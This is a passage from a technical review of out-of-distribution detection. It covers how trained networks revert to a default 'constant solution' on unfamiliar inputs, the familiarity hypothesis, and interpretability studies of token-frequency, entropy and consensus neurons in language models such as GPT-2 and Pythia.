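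The second reason is that the next anomaly may be of a different kind, and fresh examples of the same kind don't help with that. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined a Mahalanobis detector that learns from known anomalies how much weight to give each layer. The weights depended heavily on which anomalies it learned from. Shallow layers got the most weight for some medical images, middle layers for others, and deep layers for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Dadalto and colleagues illustrate the danger with two layer scores and a straight boundary fitted to separate normal examples from one group of anomalies. The boundary separates that group from normal examples but leaves whole regions on the normal side where other anomalies would go undetected.

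Selecting layers using only normal data avoids this. For each set of layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues make a histogram of the combined scores for a sample of normal pictures. They choose the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning that normal pictures get the most similar scores. The rule is plausible, but it could also select layers that give every picture the same score, normal or not. Random sets of layers did about as well on average but less reliably, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers, whichever ones are chosen. The team also compared seven selection rules on benchmarks with known anomalies, so knowledge of those anomalies may have slightly influenced the choice of rule.

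The other option is to monitor every layer. Dadalto and colleagues treat the scores from successive layers as a path, divide each layer's score by its maximum on the training data, and measure how well a new input's path matches the average path. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* standardises the score at each layer and combines the scores using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance estimate. This estimate needs far less data than one computed over activations, because it covers a few dozen layer scores instead of thousands of coordinates. The method sets its threshold by leaving out one clean example at a time, so the detector needs no examples of known attacks.

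## What trained networks do with unfamiliar inputs

The detectors described so far include a record of normal cases. Researchers can test whether a trained network also contains one by giving it inputs unlike its training data and examining the outputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs usually moved towards one fixed value, determined by the training labels alone. Many people had expected the outputs to be erratic and overconfident.

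### The best output that ignores the input

Imagine a network that has to give the same output for every input. The output that would then minimise its training loss is the *optimal constant solution*:

$$f^*_{\mathrm{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

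Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The constant solution, meaning the fixed output with the lowest average loss, gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With nine cat pictures for every dog picture, always answering "90% cat" gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for "50% cat" and 0.47 for "99% cat". A language model's classes are tokens, so its constant solution is the unigram distribution, which is the frequency of each token in the training text.

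With squared error, the constant solution is the average label. With Gaussian loss, the network outputs both a best guess $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that expresses its uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Under Gaussian loss, the constant solution is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. For a network trained to guess age on photographs of four people, aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, this is a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 18.7. Under squared error, it is just the mean. A good guess about a clear photograph should have a much smaller standard deviation, so a network that falls back on the constant solution outputs a larger standard deviation than usual.

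### Outputs drift towards the constant

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some of the unfamiliar test sets were natural, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. Others were artificial, such as blurred faces. Each network learned to classify inputs using cross-entropy, predict rewards using squared error, or predict a number using Gaussian loss.

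To measure unfamiliarity independently of the network being tested, the team trained a simple classifier to tell training examples from test examples, and recorded the average probability it gave to the correct answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. This measure can be misleading. For example, if the test set contained only the red cars from a training set of cars in every colour, the classifier would separate the sets easily, even though the network would have no trouble with red cars.

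The network's outputs were closer to the constant solution on test sets with higher scores. This trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and types of data. The evidence is weakest for text, where it comes from a single dataset. To enlarge the shift in that dataset, the team kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about examples they get wrong, familiar or not, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant solution.

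The networks with Gaussian loss predicted a higher variance as the team rotated handwritten digits or added noise to pictures of cars. The constant solution predicts this rise, but the simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs shrink towards zero, does not. Both explanations predict the same outputs for a classifier with equally common classes, because logits of zero give every class the same probability, which is also the constant solution.

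### How the biases come to determine the output

The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar activations point mostly in directions that have little effect on a neuron's weighted sum. Take a neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ and bias 2. A normal activation of $(3, 0.5)$ gives an output of $3 + 2 = 5$. An unfamiliar activation of $(0.5, 3)$ has the same length but gives $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, most of which comes from the bias. In a deep network this can repeat at each layer, until the output is close to what the biases alone would produce.

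Kang and colleagues tested this with three measurements on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They wrote each layer as $\sigma(W_i\phi_i(x) + b_i)$, where $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation that enters layer $i$.

- **Size.** They divided the average of $\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2$ on unfamiliar pictures by its average on training pictures. In the later layers this ratio fell as the pictures became stranger, and it fell further with each layer.
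- **Overlap.** They found the main directions that a weight matrix responds to, collected them in a matrix $V$, and calculated how much of the activation lies along them, $\lVert \phi^\top V V^\top\rVert^2 / \lVert\phi\rVert^2$. This share also fell. In the two-number example it falls from 97% to 3%.
- **What the biases produce.** They worked out what the network would output if the activation entering a late layer were zero, so that only the biases and the remaining layers had any effect. The result closely matched the constant solution, both for a classifier and for a network that predicts rewards.

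The last measurement, a form of ablation, is the best evidence here for a stored baseline. Setting the activation to zero removes all information about the picture, so the typical answer the network then outputs must be encoded in its parameters. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

The team also proved a theorem about much simpler networks, which have ReLU layers without biases, sort inputs into two classes, and learn by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When such networks are deep and wide, training pushes each weight matrix towards responding to a single direction. Their theorem is that the final output will be small if unfamiliar activations have almost no component along that direction in at least one layer. They did not prove that unfamiliar activations meet this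 condition, but hypothesised it because training never adjusted the weights to handle them.

A companion result covers networks with a single bias, in the last layer, and two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$. After training, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore approximates the constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set. If 90% of the training pictures show cats but half of the borderline ones show dogs, the bias will be zero, and the network's default will not favour cats.

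### Choosing a default that abstains

A designer can choose the default output, since it depends on the loss and the labels. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that either classifies a CIFAR-10 picture or abstains. The reward is $+1$ for a correct answer, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They use squared error to train a network to predict the reward for each option, and the program picks the option with the highest prediction.

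CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so anyone who names the same class every time is right once in ten tries. The average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The constant solution is therefore $-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. A network that reverts only partway can also abstain. If the prediction for the correct class moved in a straight line from $+1$ to $-3.5$, it would drop below zero after 22% of the distance.

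An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures has no such safeguard. Its constant solution gives each class a probability of 10%, and the program still picks whichever class has a slightly higher probability. In tests on four datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as pictures became less familiar, while the classifier almost never abstained. The reward predictor also received much higher rewards on unfamiliar pictures.

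The caution comes entirely from the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, each class would have a value of $+0.01$ under the constant solution, and a network that reverted to it would guess.

### Unfamiliar inputs that do not cause reversion

Some unfamiliar inputs push outputs away from the constant solution. Kang and colleagues changed digits with a standard adversarial attack, which alters each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The altered digits were easier to distinguish from the training data than ordinary test digits were, yet their outputs were further from the constant solution and their activations were larger in every layer. The attack probably works by aligning activations with the weights, the opposite of what usually happens with unfamiliar inputs.

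The other exception occurred without an attacker, in a network that estimated ages from faces. The network reverted when the team blurred the pictures but not when they added impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels), which made its activations grow and its age estimates rise. The team suspects that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus still happen to contain something the weights respond to strongly. There is no general rule yet for predicting which changes will cause reversion.

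The architecture also affects how far outputs can move. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so extreme inputs can produce extreme outputs. Layer normalisation prevents this growth because it removes the scale of a vector. It turns both $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(10, 20, 30)$ into about $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves how infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence behave far from their training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every training set. This guarantee depends on how the network is trained, because other weights could fit the same data equally well but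 produce outputs that exceed any bound.

Small real networks behaved as the theorem suggests. Those without layer normalisation continued the trend they had at the edge of the training data, while those with it levelled off. In one test, networks trained to predict a structural property of small proteins were then tested on larger ones. Their predictions explained 31% of the variation among the larger proteins without layer normalisation and 50% with it, although both kinds of network did about equally well on small proteins.

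Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded output can still be wrong. Their theorem does not show that the output settles at the constant solution, but they suggest a link between the two. When inputs have very many dimensions, the function that governs predictions in these idealised networks is nearly constant over a large region of unfamiliar inputs, which could make the predictions nearly constant too.

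Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the residual-stream vector, so a shorter vector would not be enough to cause reversion. Poor overlap with the weights could still cause it, because rescaling a vector does not change its direction.

### Detecting what is missing

If unfamiliar inputs produce weak activations, a detector can flag them without responding to anything new. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed that this is how the most successful image detectors work. They studied open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to notice objects from classes that were not in its training data. A simple and effective method looks at the highest logit. The logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer,

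$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, z_j$$

and if even the highest logit is low, the detector reports a new class. The familiarity hypothesis holds that the logit is low mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected novel ones.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a picture from a known class activated about ten features above a strength of 1, while a picture from one of the other four classes activated about six.

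The missing features could have belonged to the background, so Dietterich and Guyer also ran an experiment with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with each object outlined. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, then blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp. They counted a feature as responding to the presence of something in the object if blurring weakened it, and to an absence if blurring strengthened it.

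They then used these categories to analyse 857 pictures of new kinds of object. For the picture with the lowest top logit, features that respond when something is present and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 points of a 7.5-point drop. Another 1.1 points came from features that respond when something is absent and count against the class. Across all 857 pictures, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

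The hypothesis also led to predictions. One was that the highest logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its class, while the distance takes in every feature. The difference turned out to be large:

| AUROC for detecting new classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easier | ImageNet, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
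| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The poor results of Mahalanobis distance support the hypothesis less than they appear to, since the method has other problems that could explain them, such as the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix. If detectors respond to missing features, hiding a familiar object should also make it look new, which is a prediction more specific to the hypothesis. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC for telling them from new ones from 0.671 to 0.540, not much better than guessing.

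Learning more features also improved detection, as predicted. When a network was trained on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though detection still used only the ten original logits. Pictures of new classes still activated fewer features than pictures of known ones, which suggests that the improvement did not come simply from the network learning to represent new objects properly.

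### What familiarity detectors miss

A detector of this kind should fail whenever an anomaly appears with enough familiar features. For example, a photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal can produce a high "dog" logit, causing the detector to miss the unknown animal. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide a new object by raising any one logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later examined this weakness.

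New classes that resemble known ones cause the same problem without an attacker. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confidently mistakes the new object for a known one. The classifier of cars and trucks that labels a dog a truck makes a similar mistake, but the features the dog shares with trucks are accidental.

The obvious remedy is to look for novel features directly, but a network may have no way of representing them. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore look for the part of the input that the network's encoding leaves unexplained. They use B-cos networks, whose neurons respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as their weights. For any given input, the calculation of the whole network reduces to one linear transformation, $\theta_{1\to L}(x)$.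 Its weights show which parts of the input the network used. The novelty score measures how far this explanation differs in direction from the input itself:

$$\mathcal{G}(x) = 1 - \cos\angle\big(\theta_{1\to L}(x),\, x\big)$$

If the input is $(3, 4)$ and the explanation points along $(3, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the novelty score is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. An input of $(3, 0)$ with the same explanation scores 0. To detect anomalies in an object's identity rather than its surface, Sivaprasad and Fritz apply the formula to a later layer's activations instead of the pixels.

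The method adds a novelty score to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest normal examples. In one test, rockets are the normal class and aeroplanes are anomalies. Aeroplanes lie close to rockets in the network's activations, so their familiarity-based anomaly scores are too low, and the novelty score helps to correct this. Over eight benchmarks, the combined method reached an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. On some difficult benchmarks, it missed up to 40% fewer anomalies. On factory faults, however, it scored 0.893, far below PatchCore's 0.991.

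Part of an input can also be unexplained without being novel. A classifier learns to ignore much of its input, including familiar things that do not help with its task, so the explanation could leave out an ordinary patch of sky. Adding the familiarity score presumably reduces this problem.

### Evidence from language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with far fewer parameters than current language models. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for a comparable effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They took the last layer's activation $h$ at the end of the prompt and measured how much of its squared length lies in its largest coordinates:

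$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{largest } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

Activations were more concentrated on harder tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between level and concentration was above 0.89. Concentration also rose when multiple-choice questions had extra wrong options, when prompts were longer, and when prompts contradicted facts the model had learned.

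These tests vary difficulty, not unfamiliarity. To test unfamiliarity more directly, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial collection of facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the squared length for facts from training, 29.8% for new facts that followed from familiar rules, and 30.1% for facts outside the range of the training data. Smaller models showed no consistent trend. The order fits the familiarity hypothesis, but the differences are tiny. Even in the large models, the effect is noisy for individual prompts, so it would make a poor detector. The measure also does not change when $h$ is multiplied by a constant, so it can't be used to test whether unfamiliar activations shrink.

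*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examines outputs instead and reports that surprising text makes a language model's next-token predictions more spread out, even in a base model (one without chat training). In a controlled test, the researchers fixed a passage, added one token drawn from the model's own predictions, and compared the spread before and after. Reversion to the unigram distribution would make predictions more spread out, but other causes can too. For example, a prediction split among ten rare surnames is spread out but looks nothing like the unigram distribution.

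A stronger test is to move the default on purpose and see whether the outputs follow. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had answered it badly before fine-tuning. Their hypothesis was that the model learns a "blind guess" for such questions, the constant answer that minimises the loss over the unfamiliar training examples alone:

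$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

In one experiment, a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions approached 25% for each. The familiar examples were of the same kind in both cases, so the unfamiliar ones must have determined what the model predicted for unfamiliar questions.

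Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored $-1.75$ on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

### A default without a comparison

These studies give good evidence that trained networks have default outputs, and that the training data and the loss determine those outputs. The image networks can revert to their defaults without any part of the network comparing the input with a record of normal inputs. In the neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ and bias 2, for example, the bias adds 2 to every output. It makes up a larger share of the output for $(0.5, 3)$ only because the weights contribute 0.5, and no part of the neuron has to detect that the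 activation is unusual.

A control experiment with trivia questions makes the language-model results harder to explain this way. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned another copy with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned them regardless of familiarity. On new questions, the first copy gave this answer more often the less familiar the question was, while the second gave it about equally often at all levels of familiarity. The first copy must therefore have used something in its activations that differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

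A model that answers "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions may have a component that detects them and triggers that answer. Alternatively, fine-tuning could have made "I don't know" the default answer to every question, which the model gives unless a recalled fact outweighs it. Both mechanisms would produce the same answers, so telling them apart requires finding the components that produce the default answer and changing them.

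## Neurons that carry a default prediction in language models

Researchers have found some of the components behind default answers such as "I don't know" in chat models. The unigram distribution, a simpler default, is better understood. It is the best prediction a language model can make if it must predict the same thing in every context. Some neurons in the last layers of small models move predictions towards or away from this distribution.

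### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for such neurons in Pythia 410M, a model whose developers published its training text, so that anyone could count how often each token occurs. They measured the model's confidence by the entropy of its prediction, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, which rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. They measured the distance from the unigram distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

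$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{freq}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{model}}) = \sum_t P_{\mathrm{freq}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{freq}}(t)}{P_{\mathrm{model}}(t)}$$

Pythia's higher-entropy predictions tended to diverge less from token frequencies, much as image classifiers' predictions move towards the average label as they become more uncertain.

To find the neurons involved, the team needed a direction in the space of logits that stands for frequency. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary $V$:

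$$v_{\mathrm{freq}}(t) = \log P_{\mathrm{freq}}(t) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V}\log P_{\mathrm{freq}}(u)$$

Suppose a language had three tokens, which make up 67%, 24% and 9% of all text. The frequency direction would be about $(1, 0, -1)$. Logits of $(1, 0, -1)$ produce those percentages, and adding a positive multiple of this vector to any other logits makes common tokens more likely.

The team then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the loss changed. This is the neuron's total effect. To isolate the part that works through frequency, they took the logits after ablation, $l^{-i}$, and reset their component along $v_{\mathrm{freq}}$ to its value in the intact logits $l$:

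$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{l\cdot v_{\mathrm{freq}} - l^{-i}\cdot v_{\mathrm{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\mathrm{freq}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\mathrm{freq}}$$

Any change in loss that remains after this correction did not come through the frequency direction. For example, suppose the intact logits are $(2, 1, 1)$. If ablating one neuron changes them to $(3, 1, 0)$ and the correction restores $(2, 1, 1)$, the neuron's effect comes entirely through the frequency direction. If ablating another neuron changes them to $(2, 2, 1)$ and the correction leaves them there, none of that neuron's effect comes through the frequency direction.

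Stolfo and colleagues found several neurons in Pythia's last layer that had a large effect on the divergence and lost much of their effect on the loss when the frequency direction was held fixed. They call these *token frequency neurons*. They also found some in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where about 60% of these neurons' effect went through the frequency direction.

The neuron they examined most closely, number 417 in Pythia 410M, moves predictions closer to the unigram distribution when it is more active. Unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because Pythia, on average, gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency warrants. In the three-token language, a model that gives the most common token 90% has to lower that figure to get closer to its frequency of 67%.

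The effect also depends on context. When the input repeated an earlier passage, neuron 417 became more active, but it made predictions more confident instead of less. Perhaps suppressing common tokens sharpens a prediction when the token to be copied is rare.

Token frequency neurons are good evidence that language models store a limited kind of baseline. Their weights reflect how common each token is, and removing them shifts the output along a direction that the researchers had computed in advance. This baseline describes which outputs are usual, and the experiments do not show that the neurons compare the input with anything.

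### Entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues explained how a second group of neurons, called entropy neurons, can make a model less confident without favouring common tokens. These neurons had puzzled researchers because their output weights are large but seem to have hardly any effect on the logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so weights that did nothing should have shrunk.

The explanation involves two parts of the network. The first is the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which in GPT-2 Small turns a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. It responds very weakly to about a dozen directions in the stream, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. The second is the layer normalisation just before $W_U$, which divides the stream by its standard deviation. If $x$ is the stream without the neuron, $a$ the neuron's activation and $w$ its output weights, all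 with a mean of zero, the logits are roughly

$$l = W_U\,\frac{x + a\,w}{\mathrm{sd}(x + a\,w)}$$

Since $W_U w$ is close to zero, the neuron barely affects the numerator. But it makes the vector longer, so the denominator grows and every logit shrinks in the same proportion.

For example, let $x$ have length 10 and give logits of 4, 3 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. An entropy neuron adds 17.3 units in a direction that is at right angles to $x$ and that $W_U$ ignores. The length doubles to 20, which halves the logits to 2, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 57%, 35% and 8%. The prediction is less confident, but the ranking of the tokens is the same.

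To test this account, the team ablated neurons twice, once normally and once with the standard deviation held at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. About 80% of the effect goes through layer normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% does in Pythia and Gemma, so the explanation is incomplete for those two model families.

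An entropy neuron changes the scale of everything else in the residual stream. Anyone who judges a neuron by the tokens its output weights promote will overlook this effect. The logit lens, for example, decodes the contents of the stream but doesn't show that the neuron has rescaled them.

### What happens when text repeats

Repeated text is useful for studying these neurons because the model has an obvious reason to be confident. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. For example, after "Mr. Smith ... Mr.", they predict "Smith".

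Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once to make 200 tokens. The entropy of the model's predictions fell sharply in the second half, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The team then clipped one neuron at a time, resetting its activation to its first-half average wherever it exceeded that average in the second half. Clipping neuron 2378 of layer 11, the last layer, reduced entropy by up to a further 70%, so in normal operation this neuron must lower the model's confidence.

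This protects against confident mistakes, though it can make predictions worse when the text really does repeat. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens that GPT-2 predicted correctly but prevented very large losses on some that it got wrong. In one passage, the model confidently and wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

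The 70% figure comes from artificial passages in which every token of the second half is a copy. In 1,000 natural texts with a repeated six-token string, clipping the same neuron reduced entropy by at most 20%.

The team also traced what activates neuron 2378. When they forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, the activation stayed at about 8. The average does not contain the particular token to be copied, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. That signal is not enough on its own, because adding it to the first half of a passage, where nothing repeats, had little effect.

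In a follow-up, *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested what entropy neurons do when the context contradicts a model's stored knowledge. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and ablated the entropy neurons. If these neurons restrain copying, the models should then output "Italy" more often. Ablation had this effect, but rarely. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of the answers that had come from stored knowledge switched to the false context, compared with 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. The direction fits the hedging account, but most answers did not change, so the choice between memory and context must depend mainly on other components.

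The study extended the evidence to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that write to the neglected directions have smaller output weights than other neurons, so looking for large weights is not a reliable way to find them.

### Consensus and exception neurons

Both kinds of neuron adjust the output. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes another group that comes closer to a record of what normal text looks like. Balogh studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles.

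Seven of these neurons are each active on 79% to 91% of tokens, and each is inactive in different circumstances. Neuron 2 is active in the middle of clauses and inactive at their boundaries. Neuron 2600 is active on dates, names and currency signs, but rarely on abstract adjectives. Balogh calls the seven *consensus neurons* and counts how many are active on each token.

The number of active consensus neurons reflects how predictable the text is. Before the last MLP runs, the model's top prediction has an average probability of 0.249 when all seven are active and 0.057 when none are. The number of silent consensus neurons could therefore serve as a crude anomaly score, but it isn't clear that this would add much, since a detector could use the probability itself.

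Neuron 2123, the *exception neuron*, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mostly those where few consensus neurons are active. An earlier paper on the same layer, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), found it active on 94.7% of tokens where none of the seven consensus neurons are active and on 0.5% of tokens where all seven are. None of 1,000 random groups of one rarely active and seven often active neurons showed such a steep change, and an untrained copy of GPT-2 showed no change.

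Neuron 2123 indicates a state of the network without controlling it. Setting the neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and so does forcing it on for ordinary tokens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) These results contradict the hypothesis that the neuron switches the MLP into a special mode for difficult tokens.

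A null result could also mean that other neurons perform the same function. Four other neurons are active on nearly the same tokens as neuron 2123, but zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Even zeroing all 20 neurons that Balogh links to exceptions raises it by just 2.1%.

### Does the MLP do harm when the text is normal?

Balogh also measured how the last MLP as a whole changes the probability of the correct next token. When none of the 7 consensus neurons are active, the MLP raises this probability by an average of 0.187. The increase shrinks as more of them become active, and it becomes a decrease between 4 and 5 active neurons. The earlier paper used a slightly different measure, the rise in perplexity when the MLP's output is set to zero.

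| Consensus neurons active | Change in probability of the correct token due to the MLP | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.187 | 43.3% |
| 2 | +0.045 | 31.6% |
| 4 | +0.014 | 19.1% |
| 5 | −0.004 | 17.6% |
| 7 | −0.020 | 10.1% |

Balogh concludes that the MLP is counterproductive on normal text and that models could save computation by skipping it there. One reason to doubt this is that removing the MLP makes predictions worse at every level, including 7 of 7, as the last column shows.

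The two columns can both be correct because perplexity penalizes confident errors far more than average probability does. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 without the MLP, and 0.80 and 0.05 with it. The MLP lowers the average probability from 0.455 to 0.425, but it also lowers perplexity from 10.5 to 5. The MLP also improves accuracy. At 7 of 7, it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. Neuron 2378 similarly lowers confidence and reduces the number of confident errors, so some of the supposed harm at high consensus is probably hedging.

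The two papers also disagree about basic measurements. The earlier paper reports that neuron 2123 exceeds an activation of 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens. The later paper reports 70.9%, and gets 11.3% only with a threshold of 1.0. The earlier paper places 2.3% of tokens at 0 of 7, mainly function words such as "a" and "the". The later paper places about 0.1% there, many of them paragraph breaks and rare word fragments. The broad pattern appears in both papers, but the exact figures need an independent check.

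### Four neurons with two interpretations

Neurons 2123, 2910, 584 and 2378 of layer 11 appear in the work of both teams, who describe them very differently.

| Neuron | Stolfo and colleagues | Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| 2123 | Entropy neuron; clipping it on repeated text slightly raises entropy | Exception neuron; indicates that the consensus has broken down |
| 2910 | Entropy neuron; its activation changes when text repeats | Companion of 2123; pushes predictions towards function words |
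| 584 | Entropy neuron; clipping it on repeated text slightly raises entropy | Suppresses wrong candidates together with 2378 |
| 2378 | Entropy neuron; clipping it on repeated text cuts entropy by up to 70% | Suppresses wrong candidates together with 584 |

According to Balogh, five neurons, including 2123 and 2910, reset the prediction to a default list of "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma, which the rest of the MLP then adjusts. With the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream favours "moon" before the MLP. Adding the five neurons' output shifts the prediction towards "the", and adding the remaining neurons' output shifts it back to "moon". Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern.

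The entropy-neuron account gives reason to doubt that this is a default prediction built into the weights, although it looks like one. Balogh infers the default list from the tokens that the neurons' output weights promote. Entropy neurons write mainly to directions that $W_U$ maps close to zero, so such a list describes only a small part of what they do. The account could also explain why removing the five neurons hardly matters even though they produce 54% of the size of the MLP's output on exception tokens, a result that Balogh finds paradoxical. Entropy neurons typically have large outputs with little direct effect on the logits, although Stolfo's team identified only two of the five as entropy neurons.

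Two observations do not fit either interpretation well. First, Balogh treats neurons 584 and 2378 as a pair because they are usually active together, but clipping one moves entropy in the opposite direction from clipping the other. Second, disabling an induction head lowers the activation of neuron 2123, which suggests that repetition makes this neuron more active. An exception neuron should have low activation on repeated text, because such text is highly predictable. Counting the active consensus neurons on repeated passages would help resolve this.

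It is also uncertain whether larger models have anything similar. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large and did not find it clearly, but he checked neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so they don't identify corresponding neurons in different models. A fair test would search the whole last MLP of each model. Entropy neurons have much broader support, since two teams found them in several model families with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for token frequency neurons covers three models, the largest with 1 billion parameters.

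### An average state that decodes to common words

A default prediction could also be spread across a whole activation vector instead of a few neurons. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, trained a network in which this is easy to check. It applies its single layer again for every token, carrying forward one state vector of 2,496 numbers and a separate memory. With 130 million parameters, it reaches a perplexity of 18.1, not far behind the 16.0 of a 12-layer transformer of the same size.

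The state vectors have a typical length of about 132, and their mean vector has a length of 107, so they share a large common component. When Wang decoded this mean with the model's output matrix, the top tokens were the comma, "and", "the", "in", "to" and "a". Over the whole vocabulary, the rank correlation between the decoded scores and token frequencies was 0.46, so the mean matches the unigram distribution only loosely.

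Some of this match follows almost directly from how decoding works. The decoder is linear apart from a normalisation step, so decoding the average state gives roughly the average of all the model's logits, and any decent language model should give common tokens high logits on average. Wang shows that the average input embedding decodes to none of the same ten tokens, which rules out one trivial explanation but not this one.

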